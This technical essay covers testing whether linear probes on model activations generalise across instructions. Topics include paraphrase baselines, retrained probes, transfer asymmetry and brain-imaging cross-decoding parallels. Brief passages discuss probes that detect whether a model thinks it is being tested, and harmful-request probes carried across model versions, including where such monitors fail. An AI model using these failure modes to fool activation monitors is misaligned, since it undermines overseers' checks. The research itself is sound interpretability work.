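Probes at the last token can often recover properties that the question isn't about. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a described object was in a picture of simple shapes. At the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, probes identified the object's material 84% of the time and its size 89% of the time, with chance at 50%. They estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with a baseline of 2.0. The correct answer was "yes" in all the examples used for these probes, so the probes could not have inferred any of these properties from it.

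The question itself could sometimes reveal the answer. It always named the object's shape, so the shape probe could have scored its 100% from the text alone. Researchers can check for this by running the same questions with a blank image, where any accuracy above chance must come from the words.

The researcher can separate the answer from the property by asking a question that requires colour but whose answer doesn't reveal it. For example, each picture could show two objects, with the question "Do the two objects have the same colour?" The probe is trained to predict the colour of the left object under this instruction. If half the answers are "yes" for every colour of that object, neither the answer nor the question's wording can reveal its colour. If the probe still loses accuracy under a shape instruction, the pipeline can't have lost it because a colour name disappeared from the upcoming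 answer.

### The paraphrase baseline

Testing a probe on held-out images shows only whether it works on new images. To find out whether it also works with new wordings, the researcher has to hold out wordings too. For example, the researcher could train the probe on three wordings of the colour request and test it on a fourth wording paired with new images.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that testing a probe on new items can reveal almost nothing about its sensitivity to wording. In ten text models, he studied directions that separate prompts announcing a test from prompts that look like ordinary use. For each model he built 36 directions, each from a different pair of wordings around identical task text, by subtracting the average activation for one wording from the average for the other.

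Two directions built with the same wordings but different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine was 0.37. Because the wording defined the two classes in this study, it should matter more than in a test where the image determines the colour. Still, a direction can be almost perfectly repeatable across items and depend heavily on the prompt.

The rewordings in the paraphrase baseline should change about as much text as switching the task, have about the same length, and call for the same form of answer. Yu and Lee's one-verb result shows that the baseline can be large even when very little text changes.

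The same care applies to positions that follow the instruction. In their main experiment, Acharya and colleagues found that putting the question before a word raised the accuracy of reading its last letter from the word's own tokens by an average of 6.2 percentage points. But in a control without a preceding question, just changing the opening "The word" to "In the word" raised accuracy by 4.1 points. The remaining 2.1 points could be due to chance.

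The baseline has to come from the model under study, since training can change how much wording matters. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of Qwen2.5-VL the same videos with 13 different instructions. In the version without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), instructions with similar text tended to produce similar activations. The correlation was 0.78 at a late layer, compared with 0.14 in the tuned version. They averaged activations over the generated answers, so differences in what the models wrote also affect these figures.

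### What subtracting the paraphrase drop establishes

If switching tasks lowers accuracy by 25 points and rewording lowers it by 8, and the difference is reliable across several wordings, then switching tasks lowers accuracy more than ordinary rewording does. The 17-point difference can be attributed to the new task only if the effects of wording and task are additive, which they generally aren't.

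Suppose the average red and blue images each lie 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy is 93.3%. Rewording the request shifts all the scores by 0.75 standard deviations, which lowers accuracy by 5.3 points. Switching to the shape task shifts them by 1.5 standard deviations, 0.75 from the new wording and 0.75 from the new task, which lowers accuracy by 18.4 points from the original 93.3%. If we subtract the first drop from the second, we attribute about 13 points to the task and five to the wording, although each shifted the scores equally far.

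Subtraction doesn't remove the answer confound either. Two wordings of the colour request lead to the same answer, so a probe that has learned the answer may show almost no paraphrase drop. It will then show a large drop under the shape instruction, and subtracting the paraphrase drop will leave nearly all of it.

A large paraphrase drop can also reflect a change that affects the model's behaviour. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined a model that controls a robot. Rewording an instruction shifted the features that one part of the model computed, although a probe could still identify the task from them. Replacing these features with those from the original wording corrected the robot's behaviour. Subtracting the paraphrase drop may therefore remove a real effect of the wording on the model.

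### Changing the probe and repeating the test

Another way to test whether the probe caused the drop is to train it differently and see whether the drop persists. The simplest change is to vary the strength of the penalty on large weights. The researcher reports both accuracies at the setting chosen by validation and at a wide range of others. If a stronger penalty removes most of the drop and barely lowers same-instruction accuracy, the drop came from weights that the probe hardly needed.

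Validation under one prompt may do little to identify the right penalty. When Bakker and Louizos made the penalty up to a hundred times stronger for standard probes on all layers together, the AUC for predicting the correct option changed by at most 1.5 points on any dataset. The settings looked about equally good under the default prompt, but they might not have been under another.

A related check is to reduce the number of dimensions. The researcher finds the directions along which activations vary most under the source instruction, keeps the top 10, 30, 100 or 300, and trains a probe on each set. This discards the nearly constant directions that caused the problem in the invented example. But it may also discard information about colour, if that lies along a direction with little variance, so only settings that preserve same-instruction accuracy are informative.

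A difference-of-means probe doesn't divide by the variance. Its weights are the average red activation minus the average blue one, with the threshold halfway between. In the invented example, the weights would be 3 and 0.01, and the shift of −0.05 would change the score by only 0.0005. If this probe matches the usual one under the source instruction but has a much smaller drop, the usual probe's larger drop mostly reflects how it was fitted. However, a difference-of-means probe ignores correlations between dimensions and may read the property less accurately. Noël's directions were also differences of means, so the method doesn't guarantee independence from wording.

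Training on several wordings addresses the problem more directly. Suppose three wordings of the colour request move dimension 2 by −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The standard deviation along that dimension, over all the training data, rises from 0.01 to 0.042, and the probe's weight on it falls from 100 to 5.7. A new wording that moves the activations by another 0.05 then has little effect.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe for telling test prompts from ordinary ones misclassified 94.5% of ordinary prompts after the researchers rewrote them in a benchmark's format. Training on paired formats, so that format no longer predicted the class, reduced this to 7.2%. A vision experiment with a fixed instruction may have less to gain from such training, because the instruction can't predict the class as format did in the original training data.

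Training a probe on several wordings of the colour request does not remove the answer confound, because every wording still asks for colour. Training on the colour and shape instructions together instead tests whether one probe can work under both.

### Shuffled labels

Noël traces another check to Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks for probes in 2019. The researcher retrains the probe on randomised labels and compares its score with the original probe's. Hewitt and Liang called the difference selectivity. A probe that also does well on random labels is learning something other than the property.

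In a vision experiment, the researcher can shuffle the colour labels across images and test the probe on held-out images. Accuracy should be close to chance, and clearly higher accuracy suggests a leak between the training and test sets.

The shuffled probe has to go through the whole analysis, including any choice of the best layer. Each published score that Noël re-examined was the largest departure from chance, above or below, at any layer. When he rebuilt the directions with randomly flipped labels, their scores averaged 70% to 116% of the published ones. Comparing the published scores with chance at a single layer would have made them look much stronger.

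Shuffling can't detect whether a probe relies on the source prompt, because it breaks the link between colour and every feature, including features that predict colour only under that prompt. A probe can therefore pass this check and still fail when someone rewords the question.

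## Whether the visual information is lost, weaker or moved

If a drop remains after centring, a new threshold and a better-fitted probe, two main explanations are left. Colour may have become harder to read under the test instruction, or it may be as easy to read as before but along another direction. The old probe does badly in both cases, so the researcher has to train a new probe under the test instruction to tell them apart.

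### The retrained probe

The retrained probe uses the same training images, labels and fitting procedure as the original, but activations from instruction B. The researcher tests it on held-out images, also under B. The transfer drop then splits into two parts:

same-instruction − transfer = (same-instruction − retrained) + (retrained − transfer).

The first bracket is the fall in how well any linear probe can read colour. The second is the accuracy lost by using the old probe instead of a new one. A new probe also adapts to a mean shift or a change of norm, so the transfer accuracy in this sum should be measured after centring and, if necessary, rescaling. Otherwise the second bracket mixes the effects of a changed direction and a misplaced threshold.

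If the retrained probe does badly too, less colour information is linearly readable at that layer and position. The model may still hold the information at another position, or in a form that a flat boundary can't separate. The probe may also have had too few training images. A quick check is to retrain it on half of them. If accuracy is much lower than with the full set, more images would probably raise it further, and the first bracket is too large.

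### Two changes with the same transfer accuracy

In the earlier two-colour example, the average red and blue activations each lie 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary, and the probe is right 93.3% of the time. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the origin is the midpoint between the two averages and the horizontal axis is the class direction, the average red activation is at (1.5, 0) and the average blue activation is at (−1.5, 0).

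If instruction B rotates the class direction by 63.4°, the average red moves to (0.67, 1.34) and the average blue to (−0.67, −1.34). The averages are still three units apart, so a retrained probe again reaches 93.3%. The old probe measures only the horizontal coordinate, along which each average is now 0.67 from the boundary, so its accuracy is 74.9%.

Suppose instead that B keeps the direction the same but shrinks the separation between the colours to 45% of its original size, with the noise unchanged. The averages are now at (0.67, 0) and (−0.67, 0). The old probe again scores 74.9%, but so does the retrained one, because no other direction separates the colours better.

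| Change under B | Transfer | Transfer after centring | AUC | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of −1.5 | 74.9% | 93.3% | 0.98 | 93.3% |
| Rotation of 63.4° | 74.9% | 74.9% | 0.83 | 93.3% |
| Separation shrunk to 45% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 0.83 | 74.9% |

Centring and the AUC identify the mean shift, but they give the same results for the rotation and the weaker signal. Only the retrained probe gives different results for those two.

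An instruction can weaken visual information and move it at the same time. If the retrained probe reaches 84.1% and the transferred one 74.9%, 9.2 points of the 18.4-point drop come from a weaker signal and the other 9.2 from the old probe's poor fit.

The second bracket can be large even when the class direction hasn't moved. In the earlier example of a weakly penalised probe, the retrained probe did better only because it had learned to ignore a dimension that became noisier. The difference between the average red and the average blue had not changed. The class averages under the two instructions are therefore worth comparing, as well as the probes.

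### Do relevant prompts make information easier to read?

A retrained colour probe might do better when the instruction asks about colour. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested the equivalent idea on text. They put different prompts around the same passages, ran them through three small language models, and trained a new probe for each prompt. Some prompts asked about the property the probe had to read, some asked about another property, and some were strings of random words.

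These are some of their results, using the last layer averaged over all tokens. The toxic comment scores are F1, which combines the share of toxic comments the probe flags with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The film review scores are accuracies at telling positive from negative.

| Model and task | No prompt | Random words | Relevant prompt | Prompt for the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
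| BERT, toxic comments | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 |
| GPT-2, toxic comments | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 |
| BERT, film reviews | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.28 | 87.05 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.48 | 90.17 |

Every score here changes by less than one point. For BERT, asking about sentiment helped the toxicity probe as much as asking about toxicity did, and for RoBERTa, random words helped it more. Many of these differences are statistically significant, which isn't surprising with 64,000 test comments and 25,000 test reviews. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy had expected relevant prompts to help, but concluded that relevance had no consistent effect across tasks and models.

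They also averaged each passage's activation with a separately computed activation for the prompt, so the prompt could only shift every passage's activation by the same amount. BERT's scores for toxic comments stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 for every prompt, as expected for a pure mean shift.

These models date from 2018 and 2019 and weren't trained to follow instructions, so relevance may matter more in current ones. The study also has no transfer test. Retrained probes could have nearly constant accuracy whether the class direction stays fixed or rotates a lot under every prompt.

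### The chance-corrected ratio

To compare transfer across layers or properties, it helps to express it as a share of what a retrained probe achieves:

(transfer − chance) / (retrained − chance).

In the two-colour example, where chance is 50%, the ratio is 24.9/43.3 = 0.58 after the rotation and 24.9/24.9 = 1 after the weakening. A ratio near 1 means the old probe does about as well under B as any linear probe trained there, even if both accuracies are low. Taylor and Xu used a similar ratio in their brain-imaging study.

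The ratio is unstable when the retrained probe is close to chance. With 400 test images and a retrained accuracy of 55%, the denominator is 5 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so the ratio could take almost any value. It can also exceed 1, such as when the source instruction gives the probe a cleaner signal to learn from.

A more awkward problem is that accuracy flattens out near 100%. With the same 63.4° rotation and class averages three standard deviations from the boundary, the retrained probe scores 99.9% and the transferred one 91.0%, so the ratio of their above-chance accuracies is 0.82. At half a standard deviation, the accuracies are 69.1% and 58.9%, and the ratio is 0.46. A property that is easy to read will therefore seem to transfer better than a difficult one, even if the instruction rotated both by the same angle. For this reason, Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing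 the generalization of neural representations*, warn against interpreting the size of cross-classification accuracies.

When the two classes are equally common and the scores are roughly Gaussian, a simple fix is to convert each accuracy back to a distance in standard deviations. After centring, 74.9% corresponds to 0.67 and 93.3% to 1.5. Their ratio is 0.45, the cosine of 63.4°, and it is the same for the easier and harder versions.

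Sandhaeger and Siegel compare activation vectors instead of accuracies. Let *d*_A be the vector from the average blue activation to the average red one under A, and *d*_B the same vector under B. The strength of the colour signal under each instruction is the squared length of its vector, and the strength of transfer is *d*_A · *d*_B. If the two vectors point the same way, *d*_A · *d*_B equals the product of their lengths, which is the geometric mean of the two signal strengths. Dividing the observed *d*_A · *d*_B by this expected value gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

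Noise would inflate the squared lengths, so the researcher computes each vector once from each half of the data and multiplies the two versions. Sandhaeger and Siegel also adjust for how noisy each measurement is.

Their expected value is the geometric mean of the two within-condition strengths. It replaces a common but weaker benchmark, the smaller of the two strengths. Suppose the vectors have lengths 3 and 1 and lie 60° apart. The observed transfer is 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the within-condition strengths are the squared lengths, 9 and 1. The smaller strength is 1, so transfer looks better than perfect by the common benchmark. The geometric mean is 3, so transfer is half of what identical directions would give.

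Less transfer than expected is evidence that the directions differ, but the lack of a significant shortfall isn't evidence that they are the same, because the data may be too noisy to show one. Sandhaeger and Siegel warn that each sensor in brain imaging picks up a blend of signals from many neurons, which can make separate codes look shared but not the reverse. Averaging activations over many image patches could hide a change in the same way.

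### Measuring the angle

The cosine between the weights of probes trained under each instruction has a direct geometric meaning, but using it instead of the transfer test can mislead, because weights are noisy in thousands of dimensions. If the colours are three units apart, with unit noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, two estimates of the class direction *under the same instruction*, each from 200 new images per colour, would typically lie about 80° apart. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the error is usually smaller, and Noël's two halves agreed almost perfectly. The angle between instructions still needs to be compared with the angle between estimates made under the same instruction.

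Poulis and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true from false statements, both with no prompt and with instructions to judge whether the statement was correct. They measured the angles between the probe directions and how well the probes transferred. On factual statements, the directions with and without an instruction were almost orthogonal, while those from differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Probes trained without a prompt did not transfer consistently when an instruction was added, and on factual statements the drop in performance varied considerably between layers. This is another reason to compare two instructions with each other rather than an instruction with none.

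Even an accurately measured angle doesn't determine how much a probe's accuracy will drop. Tsatsos kept the prompts the same and changed the model, applying probes for harmful requests to later versions of four language models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. In the versions trained on another model's reasoning, the cosine rule implies that the rotation alone would leave the old probe with 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but it kept 88% to 98%. The rule assumes that noise is equal in all directions and that the probe lies exactly along the class direction, and neither is true in a real model. In the two-colour example, where both assumptions hold, a 35° rotation would lower accuracy only from 93.3% to 89.1%.

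Researchers can check whether the geometry explains a drop in transfer accuracy by predicting that accuracy from the measured vectors and noise, then comparing the prediction with the probe's actual accuracy. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* did this for neurons that respond to the value of an option. The researchers trained a classifier on options shown on one side and tested it on options shown on the other, and its performance closely matched the prediction.

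### Why transfer from A to B can differ from B to A

Transfer accuracy from A to B often differs from transfer accuracy from B to A, even though the angle between the two probe directions is the same in either order. Suppose colour lies along the same direction under both instructions, and the noise is twice as large under B. With plenty of training images, probes trained under either instruction learn this direction and score 93.3% on images under A and 77.3% on images under B. The transfer drop is therefore 16 points from A to B and −16 points from B to A. The chance-corrected ratio is 1 both ways, because it compares each result with that of a probe trained on the condition being tested.

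van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated this for brain scans. Their two datasets had identical underlying patterns over 900 locations and differed only in noise, with 16 trials for each class. Equal noise gave no asymmetry. When one dataset was very noisy and the other fairly clean, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 0.05 and above 0.4, training on the noisy one and testing on the clean one worked better than the reverse by more than 10 percentage points.

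This contradicts the intuition that cleaner training data should give better transfer. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's explanation is that many boundaries separate clean classes well, so a classifier trained on clean data may learn one that fails on noisier data. Training on noisy data gives a poorer boundary, but that boundary can still separate clean test data well.

They found a second source of asymmetry. When the informative locations in one dataset were a subset of those in the other, transfer worked better from the smaller set to the larger. With a small enough subset, this happened even at equal noise. The equivalent in a model would be a colour instruction that writes colour into five dimensions and a shape instruction that leaves it in only one of them. If each dimension separates the average colours by one standard deviation either side of the boundary, the accuracies are:

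| | Tested under colour | Tested under shape |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under colour | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained under shape | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Accuracy drops by 31 points when the probe is transferred one way and not at all the other way. The angle between the two class directions is 63.4°, the same as in the rotation example, but here it arises because four of the five signals vanished while the fifth stayed where it was. "The class direction moved" is true here, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the model now stores colour somewhere new. The fall in retrained accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1% suggests that some information was lost.

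The earlier six-colour matrix, with drops of 25 and 2 points, has ratios of 0.73 and 0.91. Unequal noise alone would leave both ratios near 1, so a partly shared code fits this matrix better.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend judging whether two codes are similar by the direction in which the probe transfers better. By the same reasoning, poor transfer in the worse direction alone is weak evidence that an instruction changed the code. The claim that it changed is much safer if the transferred probe does worse than the retrained probe in both directions.

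### One probe trained on both instructions

Another common check is to train a single probe on activations from both instructions. If the probe works under both, that doesn't necessarily mean the model represents colour in the same way under each.

A joint probe can score well even when the instruction changes the class direction. In the rotation example, the best single direction lies halfway between the two class directions, 31.7° from each. Along it, the class averages are 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, so the joint probe scores 89.9% under each instruction. That is only about three points below the retrained probe, although transfer accuracy is 74.9%.

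The effect gets stronger when the classes are further apart. If the two class directions are at right angles and the class averages lie three standard deviations from the boundary, transfer accuracy is at chance, but a joint probe still reaches 98.3%. With thousands of dimensions available, a probe can easily combine two unrelated signals.

If a joint probe succeeds, one fixed linear readout could serve both tasks, which may matter to someone building a monitor. Failure is more informative about the representation. If the joint probe scores far below both retrained probes after centring, no single direction works well for both tasks, and the two class directions probably conflict, with red under one instruction lying partly towards blue under the other.

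### Shared and task-specific colour codes in monkeys

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, ran nearly the whole set of comparisons on colour and shape. They trained two monkeys on three tasks with the same pictures, which varied independently from red to green and from a "bunny" shape to a "tee" shape. The monkeys answered by looking at one of four targets:

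| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Lower left or upper right |

A red picture required an eye movement to the lower right in C1 and to the upper right in C2. A classifier that had learned the eye movement instead of the colour would therefore have transferred poorly between the two tasks, which rules out much of the answer confound.

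The researchers trained classifiers on the firing rates of neurons in five brain regions, subtracting each task's mean rate before testing across tasks. Results were similar without this subtraction. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in controlling behaviour, colour classifiers transferred from C1 to C2 and from C2 to C1. Transfer was weaker in the parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields and the anterior inferior temporal cortex, which is part of the visual system. In these three regions, transfer also appeared later than the point at which colour could be decoded by a classifier trained and tested on the same task.

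In the striatum, a classifier could read colour within a task but did not transfer significantly between tasks. Tafazoli and colleagues conclude that these other regions use task-specific codes. We would expect a moved class direction to produce this pattern, but the samples were also smaller. The colour classifiers had 403 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, 110 in the striatum and 54 in the parietal cortex, so a weak shared code would have been harder to detect in the latter two regions.

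The comparison between C1 and S1 is closer to asking a model about colour and then about shape. In the prefrontal cortex, colour was harder to read during the shape task, even for a classifier trained on that task. The weak colour signal still transferred between the two tasks, so it had not moved entirely to a new direction. Song and colleagues found much the same when they asked vision-language models about shape.

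The monkeys also had to work out which task they were doing, so the researchers could watch the code change. When C1 came up and the last task with the same two targets had been S1, a colour classifier trained on C2 was right 64% of the time around the 40th trial of C1 and 69% around the 110th. Over the same period, the red and green responses moved further apart along the shared colour direction, so the signal grew stronger. But the colour directions in C1 and C2 also became better aligned, so the gain in transfer probably came from both changes.

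## When transfer succeeds although the representation changed

A colour probe can be as accurate under the shape instruction as under the colour instruction even if the model represents colour differently under the two. The probe's output changes only when the activations move along its weights, so most changes in the activations don't affect it. And if the activations for different colours are far apart, accuracy can stay near 100% even when the class direction has turned a long way.

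### Changes that leave the scores alone

If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, they can change along 4,095 perpendicular directions without changing a two-colour probe's score. A six-colour probe compares six scores, so its choice depends on at most five directions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the directions that affect none of the probes in a set the "probe-invisible subspace". Adding probes for shape, size and position shrinks this subspace, but even a hundred two-class probes would leave almost 4,000 dimensions.

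In a transfer test, a change in a fixed classifier's scores shows that the underlying code changed, but unchanged scores don't show that the code stayed the same. Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018) proved this for brain data in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*. Suppose a change of context adds a vector *δ* to the response to some stimulus. A linear classifier with weight vector *w* misses this change if *w* · *δ* = 0, and for any *δ*, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy that equation.

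Transfer can even miss a change in how the model represents colour. In the earlier two-colour example, the average red activation is at (1.5, 0) and the average blue one at (−1.5, 0), with noise of 1 in every direction. Suppose the shape instruction keeps this signal and adds a second colour signal at right angles, moving the averages to (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2). The class direction has turned by 53°, but the old probe is still right 93.3% of the time, so the transfer drop is zero. Only a retrained probe, which would reach 99.4%, would show that the old one misses some of the colour information.

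### Large rotations between well-separated classes

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how a probe's accuracy depends on rotation. They derived it for a probe that learns shape from red objects and then has to classify blue ones, but the mathematics is the same for two instructions:

transfer accuracy ≈ Φ(*s* cos *θ*).

Here *θ* is the angle between the two class directions, and *s* is the distance from each class average to the boundary under the test instruction, in standard deviations. Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. The formula assumes roughly Gaussian scores, a probe that points from one class average to the other, and a threshold midway between the new averages.

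If *s* is large, *θ* can grow a lot before accuracy falls noticeably. The table shows how far the class direction has to turn before the old probe is one percentage point less accurate than a retrained one, assuming the noise is equal in all directions.

| Distance from class average to boundary | Retrained probe | Rotation that costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations | 93.3% | 18° |
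| 2 | 97.7% | 23° |
| 3 | 99.9% | 41° |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 62° |

In the last row, the rotation more than halves the distance between the colours along the old probe's weights, but accuracy is still about 99%. To claim that a representation is stable, a researcher should therefore include colours that are hard to tell apart, or compare the scores themselves.

### A false finding of invariance in the visual cortex

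Brain-imaging researchers often treat above-chance cross-decoding as evidence that a region represents something the same way in two contexts. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, checked this inference in the primary visual cortex. Earlier research had established that this region's code for a pattern's position depends on the pattern's orientation, and vice versa, so a test that finds invariance there is wrong.

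Five participants each spent about eight hours in the scanner. On each trial, they saw stripes at one of four orientations through a window in one of four positions, while they reported which side of a small central ring had a gap. This task kept their eyes on the centre and drew their attention away from the stripes.

The classifiers read the activity of voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. For position, Soto and Narasiwodeyar trained each classifier to tell two opposite corners apart at a single orientation, then tested it at all four. For orientation, they trained each classifier at a single position and tested it at all four. They ran three tests on the results:

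| Test | Reading position (20 analyses) | Reading orientation (10 analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Is accuracy above chance in a new context? | Yes in all 20 | Yes in 2 of the 8 where the classifier worked in its own context |
| Does accuracy drop in a new context? | No in all 20 | Yes in all 8 of those |
| Do the classifier's scores change? | Yes in 17 | Yes in 8 |

The position classifiers were extremely accurate at every orientation because telling opposite corners of the view apart is easy. Accuracy was too close to its ceiling to reveal the change, so even a researcher who looked for a drop would have wrongly concluded that the code for position does not depend on orientation. The evidence of false positives is weaker for orientation, where the rate of two in eight is higher than the expected 5% but narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.051).

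### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The test in the last row is the decoding separability test, which Soto and colleagues had developed in 2018. It uses the classifier's scores instead of its right and wrong answers:

1. Train the classifier in one context and compute its scores for new trials in both contexts.
2. For each class, estimate the distribution of scores in each context as a smooth curve.
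3. Measure the area between the two curves, and add up the areas for all classes.
4. Shuffle the context labels 5,000 times and recompute the total each time. The result is significant if the real total is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

Suppose red images score on average five standard deviations above the boundary under one instruction and three under another. The probe classifies nearly all of them correctly under both instructions, but the two score distributions overlap by only about a third, a difference the test would easily detect.

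The test isn't always more sensitive than accuracy. In the orientation analyses, where the classifiers did much worse, it found fewer changes than the test for a drop in accuracy did. It also needs many trials, because estimating a whole distribution takes more data than estimating one percentage.

The test would need some changes for use on a vision-language model. It counts any change in the scores, including one caused by a mean shift or changed norms, so it makes sense to centre the activations and correct for scale first. The shuffling should swap the two instructions within each image, because the same images appear under both.

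Statistical significance is also less informative for model activations than for scanner data. A model's activations for a given image and prompt contain essentially no measurement noise, so wherever the text can affect them, almost any two prompts will produce slightly different scores. With enough images, the test would detect a difference between two wordings of the same request. It is more useful to compare the area for a change of task with the area for a paraphrase.

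### Reading the two kinds of test together

Soto and Narasiwodeyar treat invariance and specificity as the ends of a scale. A code is invariant if the context doesn't change it at all, and specific if the context changes it completely. They call a code between these ends tolerant if it is closer to invariance and sensitive if it is closer to specificity.

Above-chance transfer is evidence only against complete specificity, and a drop in accuracy or a change in the scores is evidence only against complete invariance. They therefore recommend running both kinds of test and combining the results:

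| | Transfer not above chance | Transfer above chance |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant change in accuracy or scores** | Inconclusive | Tolerance or invariance likely |
| **Significant change in accuracy or scores** | Specificity or sensitivity likely | Inconclusive |

By this table, the position results are inconclusive, and so is the typical result of a transfer experiment. In the six-colour example, the drop from 95% to 70% is significant with a reasonable number of images, but 70% is also far above chance. The code has changed, but the two accuracies don't show whether it is mostly shared between the instructions or mostly new.

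The same caution applies to a result from Kutluozen and colleagues. They trained probes to read the positions of people and animals from DINOv3, an image encoder, using scenes drawn in one visual style, and tested them on scenes drawn in another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. They call the contribution of the encoder's training "style-invariant" because the trained encoder's lead over an untrained one stayed at about 0.4, but a fall in correlation of that size rules out invariance in the positional code itself.

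The "tolerance or invariance likely" cell also needs care because it relies on a null result. In Soto and Narasiwodeyar's own simulation, the ability to detect a drop in accuracy disappeared much sooner than above-chance transfer did as noise increased. This contradicts their argument that the two tests are comparable because they use the same data with the same noise. At moderate noise, using the two tests together often led to the wrong conclusion that a completely specific code was tolerant. This didn't happen when they replaced the test for a drop with the decoding separability test.

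They also tried to measure how invariant a code is, using the overlap between its responses in two contexts. The measure worked well on simulated neurons, but had no detectable relationship with the true overlap when they computed it from the scores of a classifier trained on voxels to identify the stimulus. A version based on a classifier that identified the context did better, but captured only 14% of the variation.

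### Voxels, full activations and averaged tokens

Some of these false findings arise because each voxel in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so two different sets of neurons can produce the same total. In another simulation, Soto and Narasiwodeyar gave each context its own population of neurons, with the same preferences in both populations. When each voxel mixed the two populations in similar proportions, cross-decoding indicated invariance almost every time. Even when the proportions differed widely, it did so about 30% of the time.

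They also calculated how common the problem might be. With ten types of neuron and four stimuli, the mixtures of neurons that make a specific code look perfectly invariant span 80% of the dimensions of the space of possible mixtures. They conclude that most mixtures would mislead, but this doesn't follow, because a mixture chosen at random would almost never be exactly one of these, just as a random point in a room almost never lies exactly on a tabletop, which has two of the room's three dimensions. The simulation with separate populations is better evidence, because its mixture wasn't chosen to make the code look invariant.

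Their point about voxels doesn't apply when a researcher reads the full activation at one visual token, because no numbers have been added together. Their point about the classifier still applies, because a linear probe's output depends only on the directions in its weights, however complete the measurement is.

Averaging over visual tokens may reintroduce the voxel problem. This is an inference from the arithmetic below, and Soto and Narasiwodeyar did not test it. Suppose an object covers four of 16 tokens. Under the colour instruction, each of those four carries a colour signal of 3 and the rest carry none, so the average is 0.75. Under the shape instruction, all 16 tokens carry a colour signal of 0.75, so the average is the same. A probe on the average would detect no change, although the signal has fallen by three quarters at the object and has appeared in the background.

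Kutluozen and colleagues show that averaging affects what a probe can decode. They compared probes trained on the average of DINOv3's patch activations with probes trained on the encoder's single summary token. Probes on the average explained 91% of the variation in animals' positions, compared with 87% for the summary token, but only 77% of the variation in people's positions, compared with 89%. They didn't test whether averaging hides a change between conditions. A researcher can check for this by repeating the transfer test separately on the tokens that cover the object and on those that cover the background.

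Pooling can hide a change in the underlying responses but can't create one, so in brain imaging, finding a change is stronger evidence than finding none. The drop that Taylor and Xu found between two tasks is evidence that the responses changed. Hebart and colleagues found no drop in their magnetic recordings, which is weaker evidence that the responses stayed the same.

### Probes that survived a change of model

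Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from one language model to another, and they are a clear case of transfer despite rotation. He applied the probes from each of four base models to two successors. One was the instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's own developer, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on reasoning written by its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

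The main test set was XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, which might hide changes at individual positions.

Although the class direction turned by 17° to 35°, the AUC changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. These are the results for the distilled models:

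| Base model | Rotation | AUC on base | AUC on successor | Separation predicted from the angle | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The last two columns give separation as a fraction of what a probe trained on the successor achieves. The predicted fraction is the cosine of the angle.

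The changes are small partly because AUC is less sensitive to separation at high values. Losing 14% of the separation would lower an AUC of 0.900 only to 0.865. The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successors, since probes trained on the successors scored higher than the base probes had on the base models in all eight cases. This gain could offset some of the loss from rotation.

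Neither of these explains why the probes kept more separation than the angle predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. A fitted probe usually doesn't point exactly along the class direction, because fitting also accounts for noise. The class direction can then turn around the weights without changing its component along them, as a tilted pole can swing around a vertical axis while its tip stays at the same height.

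Unequal noise could have a similar effect. If a class direction turns by 35° toward a direction where the noise has twice the standard deviation, a retrained probe gains less from the new signal. The old probe then keeps 94% of the available separation, compared with 82% when the noise is equal in both directions.

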